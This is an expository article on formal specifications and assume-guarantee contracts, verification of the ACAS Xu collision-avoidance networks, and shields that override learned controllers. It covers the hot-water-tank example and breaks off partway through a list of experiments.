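# Formal specifications and contracts for systems whose internal workings are opaque

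## Specifications, contracts and systems whose workings are opaque

A formal specification is a precise, machine-readable statement of which behaviours of a system are acceptable. Engineers write it in logical or mathematical notation so that a person or a program can check the system against it step by step. The practice goes back to Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare's work on proving programs correct in the late 1960s, and for most of its history engineers applied it to programs and circuits that people had designed and could read.

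A specification leaves open how a system produces its behaviour, so the same specification can apply to twenty lines of code, a sealed chip or a neural network. A neural network's behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers, called weights, which are set by training and which nobody can read as a procedure. People who cannot follow how a system works may still be able to state what it must never do, and sometimes to check that it never does it.

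A company's purchasing software might have a payment component that receives requests from other programs, each with a payee and an amount in euros, and answers "pay" or "refuse". The company wants no more than €1,000 to leave the account on any one day. The component could come in two versions. One is ordinary code that keeps a running total for the day and refuses any request that would take the total above €1,000. The other is a neural network that takes the day's history and the new request as input and outputs "pay" or "refuse". The company trained it on past decisions, and no weight in it corresponds to the €1,000 limit.

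### Conformance

A trace is the recorded sequence of a system's externally visible events. For the payment component, one day's trace might run: €400, pay; €700, refuse; €600, pay. The spending limit divides all conceivable traces into those that respect it and those that break it, and the specification simply is the set of traces that respect it. A system conforms when every trace it can produce belongs to that set. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard form of this definition: a property is a set of infinite sequences of states, and a program has the property if the set contains every sequence the program can generate. (For a run that stops, they repeat the last state for ever.)

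A short argument shows that the readable code conforms. The total starts each day at zero, and the code never approves a payment that would raise it above 1,000, so the total never exceeds 1,000. No such argument works for the network, because it has no running total to reason about. Whether the network conforms is still just as definite a question. It fails to conform if there is any history of requests after which it outputs "pay" and the day's payments exceed €1,000.

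A specification can describe internal state without requiring the system to contain it. For example, it is natural to specify the spending limit using a running total, and a queue using the elements waiting in it. In *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Abadi and Lamport (1988) treated such internal components as a descriptive aid. On their account, a system may show a given visible behaviour if some sequence of internal states, combined with that behaviour, would satisfy the specification. One specification implements another if the second allows every visible behaviour that the first allows.

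In a short review printed with that report, Jim Saxe compared the situation to a purchase. A client orders a box with a certain circuit inside, and the manufacturer delivers a brick of epoxy that has the right wires sticking out but a different circuit sealed within. If every behaviour of the substitute, as observed on the wires, matches some behaviour of the circuit ordered, the client cannot detect the swap without breaking the brick open.

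The definition applies to each run separately, which limits what a specification can express. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) gives the example of response times. A specification can require an average below one millisecond within any single long run, but not an average over all possible runs, because no single run could violate that requirement. Most accuracy figures in machine learning are averages over many runs. For example, "the network wrongly refuses one legitimate request in a hundred" describes a population of requests, and a network can meet that figure and still overspend on a given day.

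### Preconditions, postconditions and contracts

The argument for the readable code had a gap because it assumed that every requested amount is positive. Suppose another program, perhaps trying to record a refund, requests −€5,000. The code approves the request, the bank ignores it, and the running total drops to −€5,000. A request for €6,000 then brings the total to exactly €1,000, so the code approves that too, and €6,000 leaves the account.

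Bertrand Meyer built a programming method, design by contract, around questions of who is at fault. In Meyer (1992), *Applying "Design by Contract"*, each routine has a precondition, which the caller must meet when it makes the call, and a postcondition, which the routine must meet on return. Meyer models this on a contract with a courier in Paris. The client hands over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pays 100 francs; the courier delivers it within four hours. If the parcel weighs 8 kilograms, the courier owes the client nothing. Similarly, the payment component could have the precondition "the amount is greater than zero" and the postcondition "the day's total is at most 1,000, and has grown by the amount if the answer was pay". A broken precondition is a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine. Anyone can tell which is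 at fault from the values at the interface, without reading either program.

Meyer also concluded from this that a routine should not test its precondition again, since the caller is responsible for meeting it. He thought redundant tests did harm because they add code, and any added code can go wrong. The rule is reasonable when programmers on both sides have read the contract, but much less so when the caller is a trained model or belongs to another company, because writing down a precondition does not make such a caller satisfy it.

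Preconditions and postconditions concern one call at a time. A component that runs for months, with many others acting on it in the meantime, needs conditions on whole traces. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, supplied these for the aerospace and car industries, where a manufacturer assembles subsystems from many suppliers and needs a precise division of responsibility among them. Their contract is a pair (A, G). A is the set of runs in which the environment behaves as assumed, and G is the set of runs in which the guarantee holds. Writing M for the set of runs a system can produce, the system satisfies the contract when

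M ∩ A ⊆ G.

A system conforms to a contract if every run that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee. If M is the set of the system's runs, and A and G are the sets of runs that meet the assumption and the guarantee, this condition can be written as M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, which means that each run lies in G or outside A. The equivalent form M ∩ A ∩ ¬G = ∅ suits automated verification, because a program can check it by searching for a run that meets the assumption but breaks the guarantee.

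For the payment component, let A be the set of traces in which all amounts are positive, and let G be the set of traces in which at most €1,000 leaves the account per day.

| One day's trace | In A? | In G? | Does the contract allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| €400 pay, €700 refuse, €600 pay | yes | yes | yes |
| €400 pay, €700 pay | yes | no | no |
| −€5,000 pay, €6,000 pay | no | no | yes |
| −€5,000 refuse, €300 pay | no | yes | yes |

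In the third row, six thousand euros are gone, but the component has still satisfied its contract, because a contract requires nothing of a component once its assumption fails. The running example used by Benveniste and his co-authors has the same problem. A control unit should switch an output on only when two inputs, a and b, are both on. If a fault makes the control unit switch the output on while a is off, a monitoring unit shuts the output off. The combined contract assumes that the two units are never faulty at the same time. If they are, the output can come on while a is off, which the monitoring unit is meant to prevent, and the system still satisfies its contract.

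Abadi and Lamport insisted in the 1993 paper that an assumption does not constrain the environment, since the system cannot control its environment. The designer of a keyboard program may assume that a typist never presses two keys at once, but cannot write the program so that it prevents this. Under Meyer's scheme, one can at least tell who is at fault when an assumption fails. The formula M ∩ A ⊆ G does not assign fault, and somebody else has to show that the environment behaves as A describes.

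The assumption deserves as much scrutiny as the guarantee, because a supplier can make any contract easier to satisfy by narrowing A. If A contains no runs, every system satisfies the contract. Benveniste and colleagues therefore ranked contracts by both parts, so that one contract dominates another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Any system that satisfies the dominating contract also satisfies the other, so a buyer can replace a part without reverifying the whole machine. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) later connected this and other theories of contracts and interfaces, for software and for physical systems, through a single abstract notion of a contract.

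### Two ways of being opaque

People call a system opaque in two different situations, and the available checks differ.

In one sense, a system is opaque when outsiders are not allowed to inspect its internals. Another company's purchasing agent, reachable only over a network connection, is opaque in this sense even if its code is clear. An outsider can send it test requests, record its traces, and inspect each payment before it reaches the bank. A recorded trace can show that the agent broke the limit, but no number of good traces can show that it never will, because the next request may be one that nobody has tried. The outsider can also ask the owner for a formal proof and run it through a proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of a fixed logic. The owner, who has access to the code, then has to produce the proof, but the outsider still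 needs some assurance that it concerns the same program that answers the requests.

In the other situation, the system's internals are open to inspection, but people cannot understand them. The company that owns the payment network, for example, has every weight on file but cannot tell from them how the network works. The weights still define a fixed arithmetic function, built from multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps, and a program can analyse that function even if no one understands it. The program can search for a run in M ∩ A ∩ ¬G over a whole range of inputs at once, including inputs that no tester would have thought of. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, which tends to rise steeply with the size of the network and of the input range. The result also holds for only one set of weights, so the company has to repeat the proof if it retrains the network.

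The client cannot see inside Saxe's brick, but the manufacturer can. Many AI systems are opaque to both, because the customer cannot see the weights and the developer can see them but does not know what they compute.

### Safety and liveness

The spending limit is an example of what computer scientists call a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. They call a requirement that something good eventually happens, for instance that the component eventually pays every valid invoice, a liveness property. "Safety" is a technical term here, and the bad thing need not be dangerous.

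Alpern and Schneider made the distinction exact by asking what a finite piece of a trace can settle. P is a safety property if every infinite trace σ outside P has gone irreparably wrong by some identifiable point:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ P,

where σᵢ stands for the first i states of σ. Once €1,100 has left the account on Monday, nothing that happens on Tuesday repairs it. P is a liveness property if every finite trace α, however unpromising, has some continuation β with αβ in P. An invoice that has waited for three years might still be paid tomorrow, so no unfinished trace refutes the demand for eventual payment.

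They also proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every trace except those that are in S but not in P. The traces common to S and L are exactly those in P, and L is a liveness property. A specification author can therefore always separate what the system must never do from what it must eventually do, which is useful because the two require different proofs. To prove a safety property, one finds a condition that stays true at every step, as in the argument about the running total. A liveness proof has to show that the system keeps getting closer to the required event.

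Prohibitions alone make a poor specification. Abadi and Lamport remarked in 1993 that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. A payment component that refuses all requests, for example, never exceeds its spending limit. Designers often replace a liveness requirement with a deadline. "Pay every valid invoice within thirty days" is a safety property if the trace records dates, because a violation is evident on day thirty-one. But the deadline can conflict with the spending limit. If invoices worth €50,000 arrive on one day, no component can respect both, so the contract also needs an assumption about how much callers will submit.

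Liveness also causes trouble when contracts are combined. Suppose a buying agent guarantees to pay eventually if the seller eventually ships, and a selling agent guarantees to ship eventually if the buyer eventually pays. Each guarantee supplies the other's assumption, but the trade may never happen, because two agents that each wait for the other satisfy both contracts. Abadi and Lamport showed this with a pair of circuits exchanging signals. They also showed that the same circular reasoning is sound when "never" replaces "eventually", because if neither agent is the first to break its promise, neither promise is ever broken. Their general theorem allows guarantees to include liveness, provided that the assumptions about the environment are safety properties.

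### Proving in advance and enforcing during the run

A proof made before the system runs covers every possible run. It requires access to the system's internals, or to a faithful description of them, and enough computing power to complete the proof. Runtime enforcement requires much less. An enforcement program checks each action as the system proposes it and blocks or replaces any that would violate the specification.

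A wrapper of a dozen lines could enforce the payment network's daily limit of €1,000. It keeps its own running total and forwards the network's answers, but changes "pay" to "refuse" whenever the payment would take the day's total above the limit. It can also refuse negative amounts, which removes the assumption that callers never send them, although Meyer advises against redundant tests. The network and the wrapper together then respect the limit whatever the weights are, and only the wrapper's short, readable code has to be proved correct. The same wrapper would work for the other company's agent.

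The wrapper can enforce a spending limit only if every payment passes through it and it has a harmless action to substitute for a forbidden one. Refusing a payment is harmless in a way that no single command is for a car at speed. The wrapper can prevent overspending, but it cannot make the network pay an invoice that the network keeps rejecting. In general, what a monitor can enforce depends on what it can observe and change.

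Either route guarantees that the property holds if the assumptions hold, whether the system is a network, a driving system or an AI agent. The assumptions usually include a world model, which is a mathematical description of the environment. Less visible assumptions include that the program in use is the one that was analysed, that the verification tool has no bugs, and that the hardware works as its manual describes. The trusted base of a guarantee is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

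### How a correct proof can fail to protect anyone

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket crashed about 40 seconds after take-off, a loss that press reports put at half a billion dollars. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane*, traced the crash to a contract that nobody had written into the code. A calculation in the guidance software, which served no purpose after lift-off, converted the flight's "horizontal bias" from a 64-bit number to a signed 16-bit integer, which can hold only values below 32,768. The value was too large, so the conversion raised an error that no part of the program caught, and the on-board computers shut down.

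The engineers had examined the conversions that might overflow. They protected four of seven variables and left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload under 80 percent. For the horizontal bias, they had an analysis showing that an overflow could not occur. Jézéquel and Meyer stressed that this analysis was correct for the trajectory of Ariane 4, the rocket for which the software had been written, but Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory.

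This is model error, a mismatch between the world model and the world. The reasoning was valid, but its premise was no longer true. The payment component can fail in the same way. Its proof concerns the amounts in the requests. If the bank adds a fee or converts from dollars at a bad rate, more than €1,000 can leave the account even though every recorded amount is within the limit. A proof about the records cannot rule this out unless something else links the records to the money.

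Jézéquel and Meyer believed that an explicit precondition, requiring the horizontal bias to be no greater than a stated maximum, would probably have saved the rocket. They conceded that the check would most likely have been turned off during the flight for performance reasons. Their argument therefore depends on reviewers seeing the precondition and comparing it with the new trajectory. That seems plausible, given how much checking the project did, but no formal proof supports it. A check left on in flight would also have needed a safe response to a violation, since an uncaught error had brought the computers down.

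Ken Garlington replied in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* that the people who write an assertion can get it wrong, and that even independent authors can make the same mistake. He called Jézéquel and Meyer's published precondition neither correct nor complete. One defect is that it sets only an upper bound. A signed 16-bit integer also has a lower bound, so a large enough negative value would meet the precondition and still overflow.

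A flaw of that kind is a specification error, a mismatch between the specification and what people wanted. The spending limit has one as well. A caller can have €1,000 paid one minute before midnight and another €1,000 one minute after, and both versions of the component will have conformed, but a company that wanted to cap its losses from a single fraud would not think the limit had worked. A monitor that tests the assumptions against incoming data can sometimes catch model errors during a run, but it can't detect a specification error, because every check passes. Specification errors usually come to light when somebody objects to a result that the specification allows.

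## Proofs about an aircraft collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It receives the position and speed of a nearby aircraft and advises its own aircraft to hold course or to turn. Its designers worked out the best advice in advance for a very large number of situations and stored the results in a table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for current aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate it. The networks take up less than 3 megabytes, and *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that they performed as well as the table in simulation.

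As with the payment network, people can inspect the weights of these networks but cannot understand them. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Reluplex* that such tests cannot rule out faulty advice, because distances, angles and speeds vary continuously and a bad input can lie between any two tested inputs. They set out to prove properties of the networks instead.

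### The networks and their properties

There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ, the time in seconds until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the angle of the intruder from the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
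- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft in feet per second

The five outputs are scores for the advisories "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. The network has six layers between its inputs and outputs, with 300 ReLU units in total. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum z of the values in the previous layer and outputs z if it is positive and zero otherwise.

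Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Each is a small contract, with a range of inputs as the assumption and a condition on the scores as the guarantee. Three of them, with s for score, are:

φ₁: ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1145, v_int ≤ 60 ⇒ s(clear) ≤ 1500

φ₃: 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 ⇒ s(clear) is not the lowest score

φ₈: 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200, 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200 ⇒ s(weak left) or s(clear) is the lowest score

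Property φ₁ requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay low when the intruder is far away and much slower. φ₃ forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. φ₈ applies to one network, for a previous advisory of weak left and τ = 100, and allows it only to continue the weak left turn or end the alert.

The properties describe what engineers expect of sensible advice: no unnecessary turns, no stray alerts in regions where the advice should be uniform, and no strong turns when there is plenty of time. Katz and colleagues mapped a head-on encounter, colouring each position of the intruder by the best advice, and the map shows large regions of one colour. They drew it from a finite set of inputs, so it could not show whether a region was uniform throughout.

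### How a verifier searches for a violation

A verifier treats the network as a system of equations and searches for a solution that meets the assumption but violates the guarantee. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the violation by running the network on the input from that solution. If it shows that no solution exists, the property holds for the whole input range.

The following network is small enough to check by hand. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU units a and b, and one output y:

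a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 0.5)

y = a − b

Suppose the specification requires y ≤ 0.6. The simplest method, interval bounds, computes the range of possible values at each step from input to output. Since x is at most 1, a lies between 0 and 1. Since x − 0.5 is at most 0.5, b lies between 0 and 0.5. So y is at most 1 − 0 = 1, which is correct but too weak to prove the specification. The bound is weak because it combines the largest a, which requires x = 1, with the smallest b, which requires x ≤ 0.5, and no input meets both conditions.

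Splitting into cases removes the slack, because each unit is either on or off, and in either case y is a linear function of x.

| Unit a | Unit b | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x ≤ 0 | y = 0 |
| on | off | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | y = x, at most 0.5 |
| on | on | x ≥ 0.5 | y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 |
| off | on | none, since x cannot be both ≤ 0 and ≥ 0.5 | – |

The output never exceeds 0.5, so the specification holds. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, a 91-digit number, so a verifier has to avoid checking most of them.

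Linear bound propagation helps with this by enclosing each undecided unit between two straight lines, which preserves some information about how the units depend on the same input. Over the whole range, a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≥ (x − 0.5)/2. Subtracting the second bound from the first cancels x and gives y ≤ 0.75. That is better than 1 but still not enough, so the verifier splits on a. If x ≤ 0, then a is zero and y cannot be positive. If x ≥ 0, then a = x, and since b is never less than x − 0.5, y ≤ 0.5, so the verifier doesn't need to split on b. Alternating between bounding and splitting in this way is called branch and bound.

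No known method for verifying networks is fast on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but an algorithm that always found solutions quickly could also be used to solve thousands of other problems for which no fast algorithm is known.

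Their proof turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a whole list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and compute "not p" as 1 − p. A clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ then becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if none is. Adding up the outputs for n clauses gives n exactly when one assignment satisfies them all. (Further units force each input to lie close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that quickly answered every question about every ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly as well. The theorem concerns the worst case, and a trained network may be much easier to analyse than one built from a logic puzzle.

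### Reluplex in 2017

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a ReLU unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, repairs these inconsistencies one by one, and splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. After Reluplex had split about 10 percent of the units, the bounds were often enough to determine which case applied to each of the others. In a test using two of the networks, Reluplex solved all eight easy problems, whereas the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three within four hours.

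Reluplex proved φ₁ for 41 of the 45 networks, taking more than two and a half hours each on average, and timed out on the other four. It proved φ₃ for all 42 networks to which the property applied, and φ₄, the corresponding property for a slower intruder flying away straight ahead, for the same 42. It also proved four properties that each concern one network. It timed out on φ₇, which forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large and places almost no restriction on the other inputs.

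Two properties, φ₂ and φ₈, failed. φ₂ concerns the same distant, slow intruder as φ₁ and requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks tested. Katz and colleagues then concluded that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and the error was in the specification, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. For φ₈, they concluded that the network was at fault. The violating input exposed a disagreement between the network and the table that simulations had also shown, and they planned to retrain the network. In both cases the verifier returned an input and the network's scores for it, and people had to decide whether to change the property or the network.

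### The competition of 2026

Developers of verification tools have compared their tools on a shared set of problems every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reported results for thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The set still included ACAS Xu, now with 186 problems, the first four properties applied to all 45 networks, and a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, solved every ACAS Xu problem, including the φ₇ problem that Reluplex had failed to solve. They found that the property held in 139 problems and failed in 47. Thirty-five of the failures should be the violations of φ₂ that Katz and colleagues had excused in 2017, since the benchmark still contains that property.

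An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it. These are robustness properties, which require the label to stay the same if an image changes by no more than a stated amount. The allowed changes ranged from altering a single pixel to slightly altering all 150,528 values in the image. Each property covers only images close to one original, whereas φ₁ covers every encounter with a distant, slow intruder.

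A network's size is therefore a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 robustness problems for much smaller image classifiers, a set chosen because many of the problems had been hard to solve. No tool proved any property of the three traffic-sign classifiers, although α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of those 45 problems. The competition also included two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. Their designers had limited them to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters to make verification feasible, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties.

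On the same transformers, a tool called ACT, which placed tenth overall, reported proofs of all 200. The proofs may have been correct, but the competition had no good way to check them. The organisers score a proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's creators had removed the images for which they could find one. They warned that the benchmark might not reveal unsound verifiers, which declare false properties true.

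Across the competition's main benchmarks, the organisers recorded 94 results from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. Two researchers produced Vibecheck, which came second with no such results, in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anyone who relies on a proof from one of these tools has to trust the whole tool. Some developers have begun to make verifiers write out their proofs so that a small proof checker can confirm them, and Ladner and colleagues named this as a longer-term requirement for the competition.

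### Rounding

The hand calculation above used exact arithmetic, but computers store most fractions only approximately. In the usual 64-bit format, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. A network that computes this sum in that format violates "y ≤ 0.3", even though the exact sum satisfies it.

Rounding affects the verifier as well as the network. Reluplex worked with rounded numbers because computing with exact fractions is usually at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee that they are sound.

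The competition's organisers faced the same difficulty when they judged counterexamples. In earlier years they accepted an input that met the specification within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be scored as correct. Under the 2026 rules the input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result does not count against tools that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues called this a compromise. It makes borderline verdicts reproducible within the competition, but other software may still give different verdicts.

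Leaving a margin between the proven bound and the permitted limit avoids most rounding problems. The small network above never outputs more than 0.5, so rounding cannot push its output past the permitted 0.6. Properties such as φ₃, which only compare scores, have no margin unless someone adds one. PyRAT instead accounts for rounding in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor.

### From the network to the flight

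Even an exact proof of all ten properties would not show that the aircraft avoids collisions. In φ₃, the intruder is at most 1,800 feet ahead, and the two aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more. Their paths meet in under a second, and even a strong turn changes the heading by less than three degrees in that time. The network satisfies φ₃ if it advises any turn, in either direction, even if the turn comes too late to help.

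Proving something about the flight requires analysing the closed loop, in which the network's advice changes the aircraft's course, the new course changes the network's next inputs, and the advice also determines which of the 45 networks runs next. The contract then covers whole flights and guarantees that the aircraft never collide, provided that the sensors, pilots, aircraft and intruders behave as the world model assumes. Katz and colleagues had suggested combining their method with existing work on the safety of the table for this purpose.

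Bak and Tran carried out such an analysis in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They rounded the state of the encounter to a finite grid and worked backwards from collisions to the situations that could lead to them. They assumed perfect sensors, advisories followed at once, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favoured the system. Their finding that it was unsafe is harder to dismiss because these conditions were easier than those of real flight. A proof of safety under the same assumptions would have been weak evidence about real encounters, in which intruders turn and sensors err. The finding applies to an approximation of an early prototype, and it does not contradict the proofs of φ₁ or φ₃, since networks can satisfy both and still steer an aircraft into a collision.

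### Whether a proof can ignore the internals

All ten properties concern only inputs and outputs, but Reluplex needed the network's weights to prove them. SobolBox, another 2026 competitor, treats the network as a black box. It samples inputs and searches for more extreme outputs around the most extreme ones it has found. If none of them violates the specification, it reports that the property holds. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox reported that 115 properties held for ACAS Xu, where the organisers recorded no errors, but they recorded two incorrect results for a set of image generators.

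The leading verifiers use the weights but no explanation of what the weights do, so they have to rely on case splits. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply such explanations by working out the procedure a trained network follows. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tested whether an explanation makes a proof shorter. They proved lower bounds on the accuracy of single-layer transformers trained to return the largest of K numbers. Such a bound is weaker than φ₁ because it allows a certain share of answers to be wrong.

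The crudest proof runs the model on every possible input and counts the correct answers. If the input is four numbers (K = 4), each with 100 possible values, that takes 100 million runs, and each additional number multiplies the number of runs by 100. A shorter proof starts from an explanation, such as that the model finds the largest number and copies it to the output, and uses the weights to calculate how far the model can depart from that explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program V(θ, E) that takes the weights θ and the explanation E and returns a worst-case bound on performance. The bound is valid even if the explanation is poor, but it will be loose or take long to calculate, so the result also measures the quality of the explanation.

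Gross and colleagues tried proof strategies that drew on different amounts of understanding. They found preliminary evidence that more understanding gives shorter proofs, and that tighter bounds were associated with explanations more faithful to the model. The evidence comes from one toy task, and they could only slightly shorten the part of the proof about how the model turns the number it has selected into an answer. The evidence suggests that understanding helps when a guarantee must cover all inputs and there are too many to enumerate, but it does not show that proofs in general need understanding, since α,β-CROWN handled VGG16 without any.

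The main obstacle was what they called compounding structureless errors. An explanation never accounts for the weights completely, and the remainder has no pattern that a proof can use. The proof must use the worst case for each part of the remainder, and these worst cases add up until the bound is useless. Interval bounds on the hand-worked network had the same defect on a small scale when they paired values of a and b that never occur together.

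Gross and colleagues suggested that typical-case "heuristic guarantees" might help. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has proposed going further and replacing proofs with heuristic explanations, which produce an estimate instead of a bound. The estimate is calculated as if any two quantities were independent unless the explanation includes a connection between them, and a better explanation can revise it.

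In the hand-worked network, for example, suppose that x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and we want to estimate how often y exceeds 0.6. Treating a and b as independent gives an estimate of 17 percent. But b switches on whenever x passes 0.5 and from there cancels any further growth in a. Including that connection lowers the estimate to zero, which is correct. Nothing in the first estimate showed that it was wrong, and overlooking a connection can just as easily make an estimate too low. A heuristic explanation might still be worth having for a network too large for any proof, provided its users can tolerate occasional violations of φ₁ and φ₃.

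## Shields that correct a learned controller

The proofs about ACAS Xu depended on the networks' weights, so retraining a network voids its proofs. A shield avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the internals of the learned controller. It is a small program that checks each action the controller chooses before it takes effect, and overrides the controller only if the action could lead to a violation.

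In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues proposed shields for systems that respond continuously to their inputs, and tested them on hardware designs. They reasoned that even a complex system tends to have only a few critical properties, which are fairly easy to specify. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. The agent is dangerous while it learns because it discovers that an action is harmful by taking it.

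The wrapper around the payment network was a very simple shield. It could act at the last moment because it could always refuse a payment. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so its shield must compute in advance which situations leave no way to avoid going over.

### Computing the safe actions

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrated the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second at all times. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save energy, but it isn't given the relation between the water level and the heater's consumption.

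The specification is a formula in temporal logic, a notation in which G means "at every moment" and X means "one step later". The rule about closing the valve, for example, is

G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close).

A standard algorithm converts such formulas into an automaton, which is a finite set of states with rules for moving between them after each event. Here the automaton tracks the valve's position and how much longer it must stay there, and any violation leads to an error state. A second automaton, the world model, contains the possible water levels and the changes that the stated flows allow. It omits the heater's energy use, which does not affect safety.

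Combining the two automata gives a safety game. The agent chooses the valve position, the environment chooses the flows, and the agent loses if the game ever reaches an error state. To find the states from which the agent can avoid losing for ever, an algorithm works backwards from the unsafe ones:

D₀ = the unsafe states

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ plus every state in which, whatever the agent does, some move of the environment leads into Dₖ

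The algorithm stops when a round adds nothing. In the tank example, whole-litre levels from 1 to 99 are safe, and the algorithm takes two rounds to find all the other states that the agent must avoid.

| Valve | Seconds it must still stay there | Levels added in round 1 | Levels added in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | 1 | 1 | – |
| closed | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| open | 1 | 98, 99 | – |
| open | 2 | 98, 99 | 96, 97 |

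For instance, if the level is 2 and the valve must stay closed for two more seconds, the tank may lose a litre in the first second and run dry in the next. A third round adds nothing, because even at level 1, an agent that is free to move the valve can open it, and the inflow of at least one litre per second then matches the greatest possible outflow.

The shield permits an action only if no move of the environment can lead from it to a state in the table. Closing the valve uses up one of the three seconds, and the tank may lose a litre in that time, so the shield permits closing only at level 4 or above. Opening the valve may add two litres in the first second, so the shield permits opening only at level 93 or below. Alshiekh and colleagues obtained the same two thresholds from a game with 602 states. A shield that checked only one second ahead would let the agent open the valve at level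 97, and the tank could overflow a second later.

They also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if some environment consistent with the world model could cause a violation after that action, whatever the agent did next. A coarser world model is consistent with more environments, so the shield is more restrictive.

### Before or after the agent's choice

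A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions at each step, or let the agent choose freely and replace an unsafe choice. With a list, the agent makes the final choice among the safe actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review by several of the method's developers, notes that some common learning algorithms already have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. Replacing unsafe choices works with any controller, including one that has finished training, and requires no change to it.

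Correction complicates learning because the reward follows an action the agent did not choose, as when the agent tries to close the valve at level 2 and the shield keeps it open. Alshiekh and colleagues considered penalising the agent's choice, which discourages it but does not guarantee that the agent will stop making it. They also considered assigning the reward to the agent's choice, but the agent may then keep proposing unsafe actions because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Either way, the shield has to remain in place after training. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions and have the shield take the first safe one, which allows the agent to learn about several actions in one step.

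The shield and the environment together form another environment that reinforcement-learning theory covers. Any algorithm that provably converges on the best behaviour in such environments therefore still converges with a shield, provided that the shield's rule for replacing actions does not change.

Alshiekh and colleagues ran experiments in four settings:

- **Grid worlds.** A robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or a moving opponent. In one of the two grids, it also could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps. Only unshielded robots incurred penalties for violations. In the larger grid, the only robot to find the best path submitted rankings of three actions and received no penalty for corrections.
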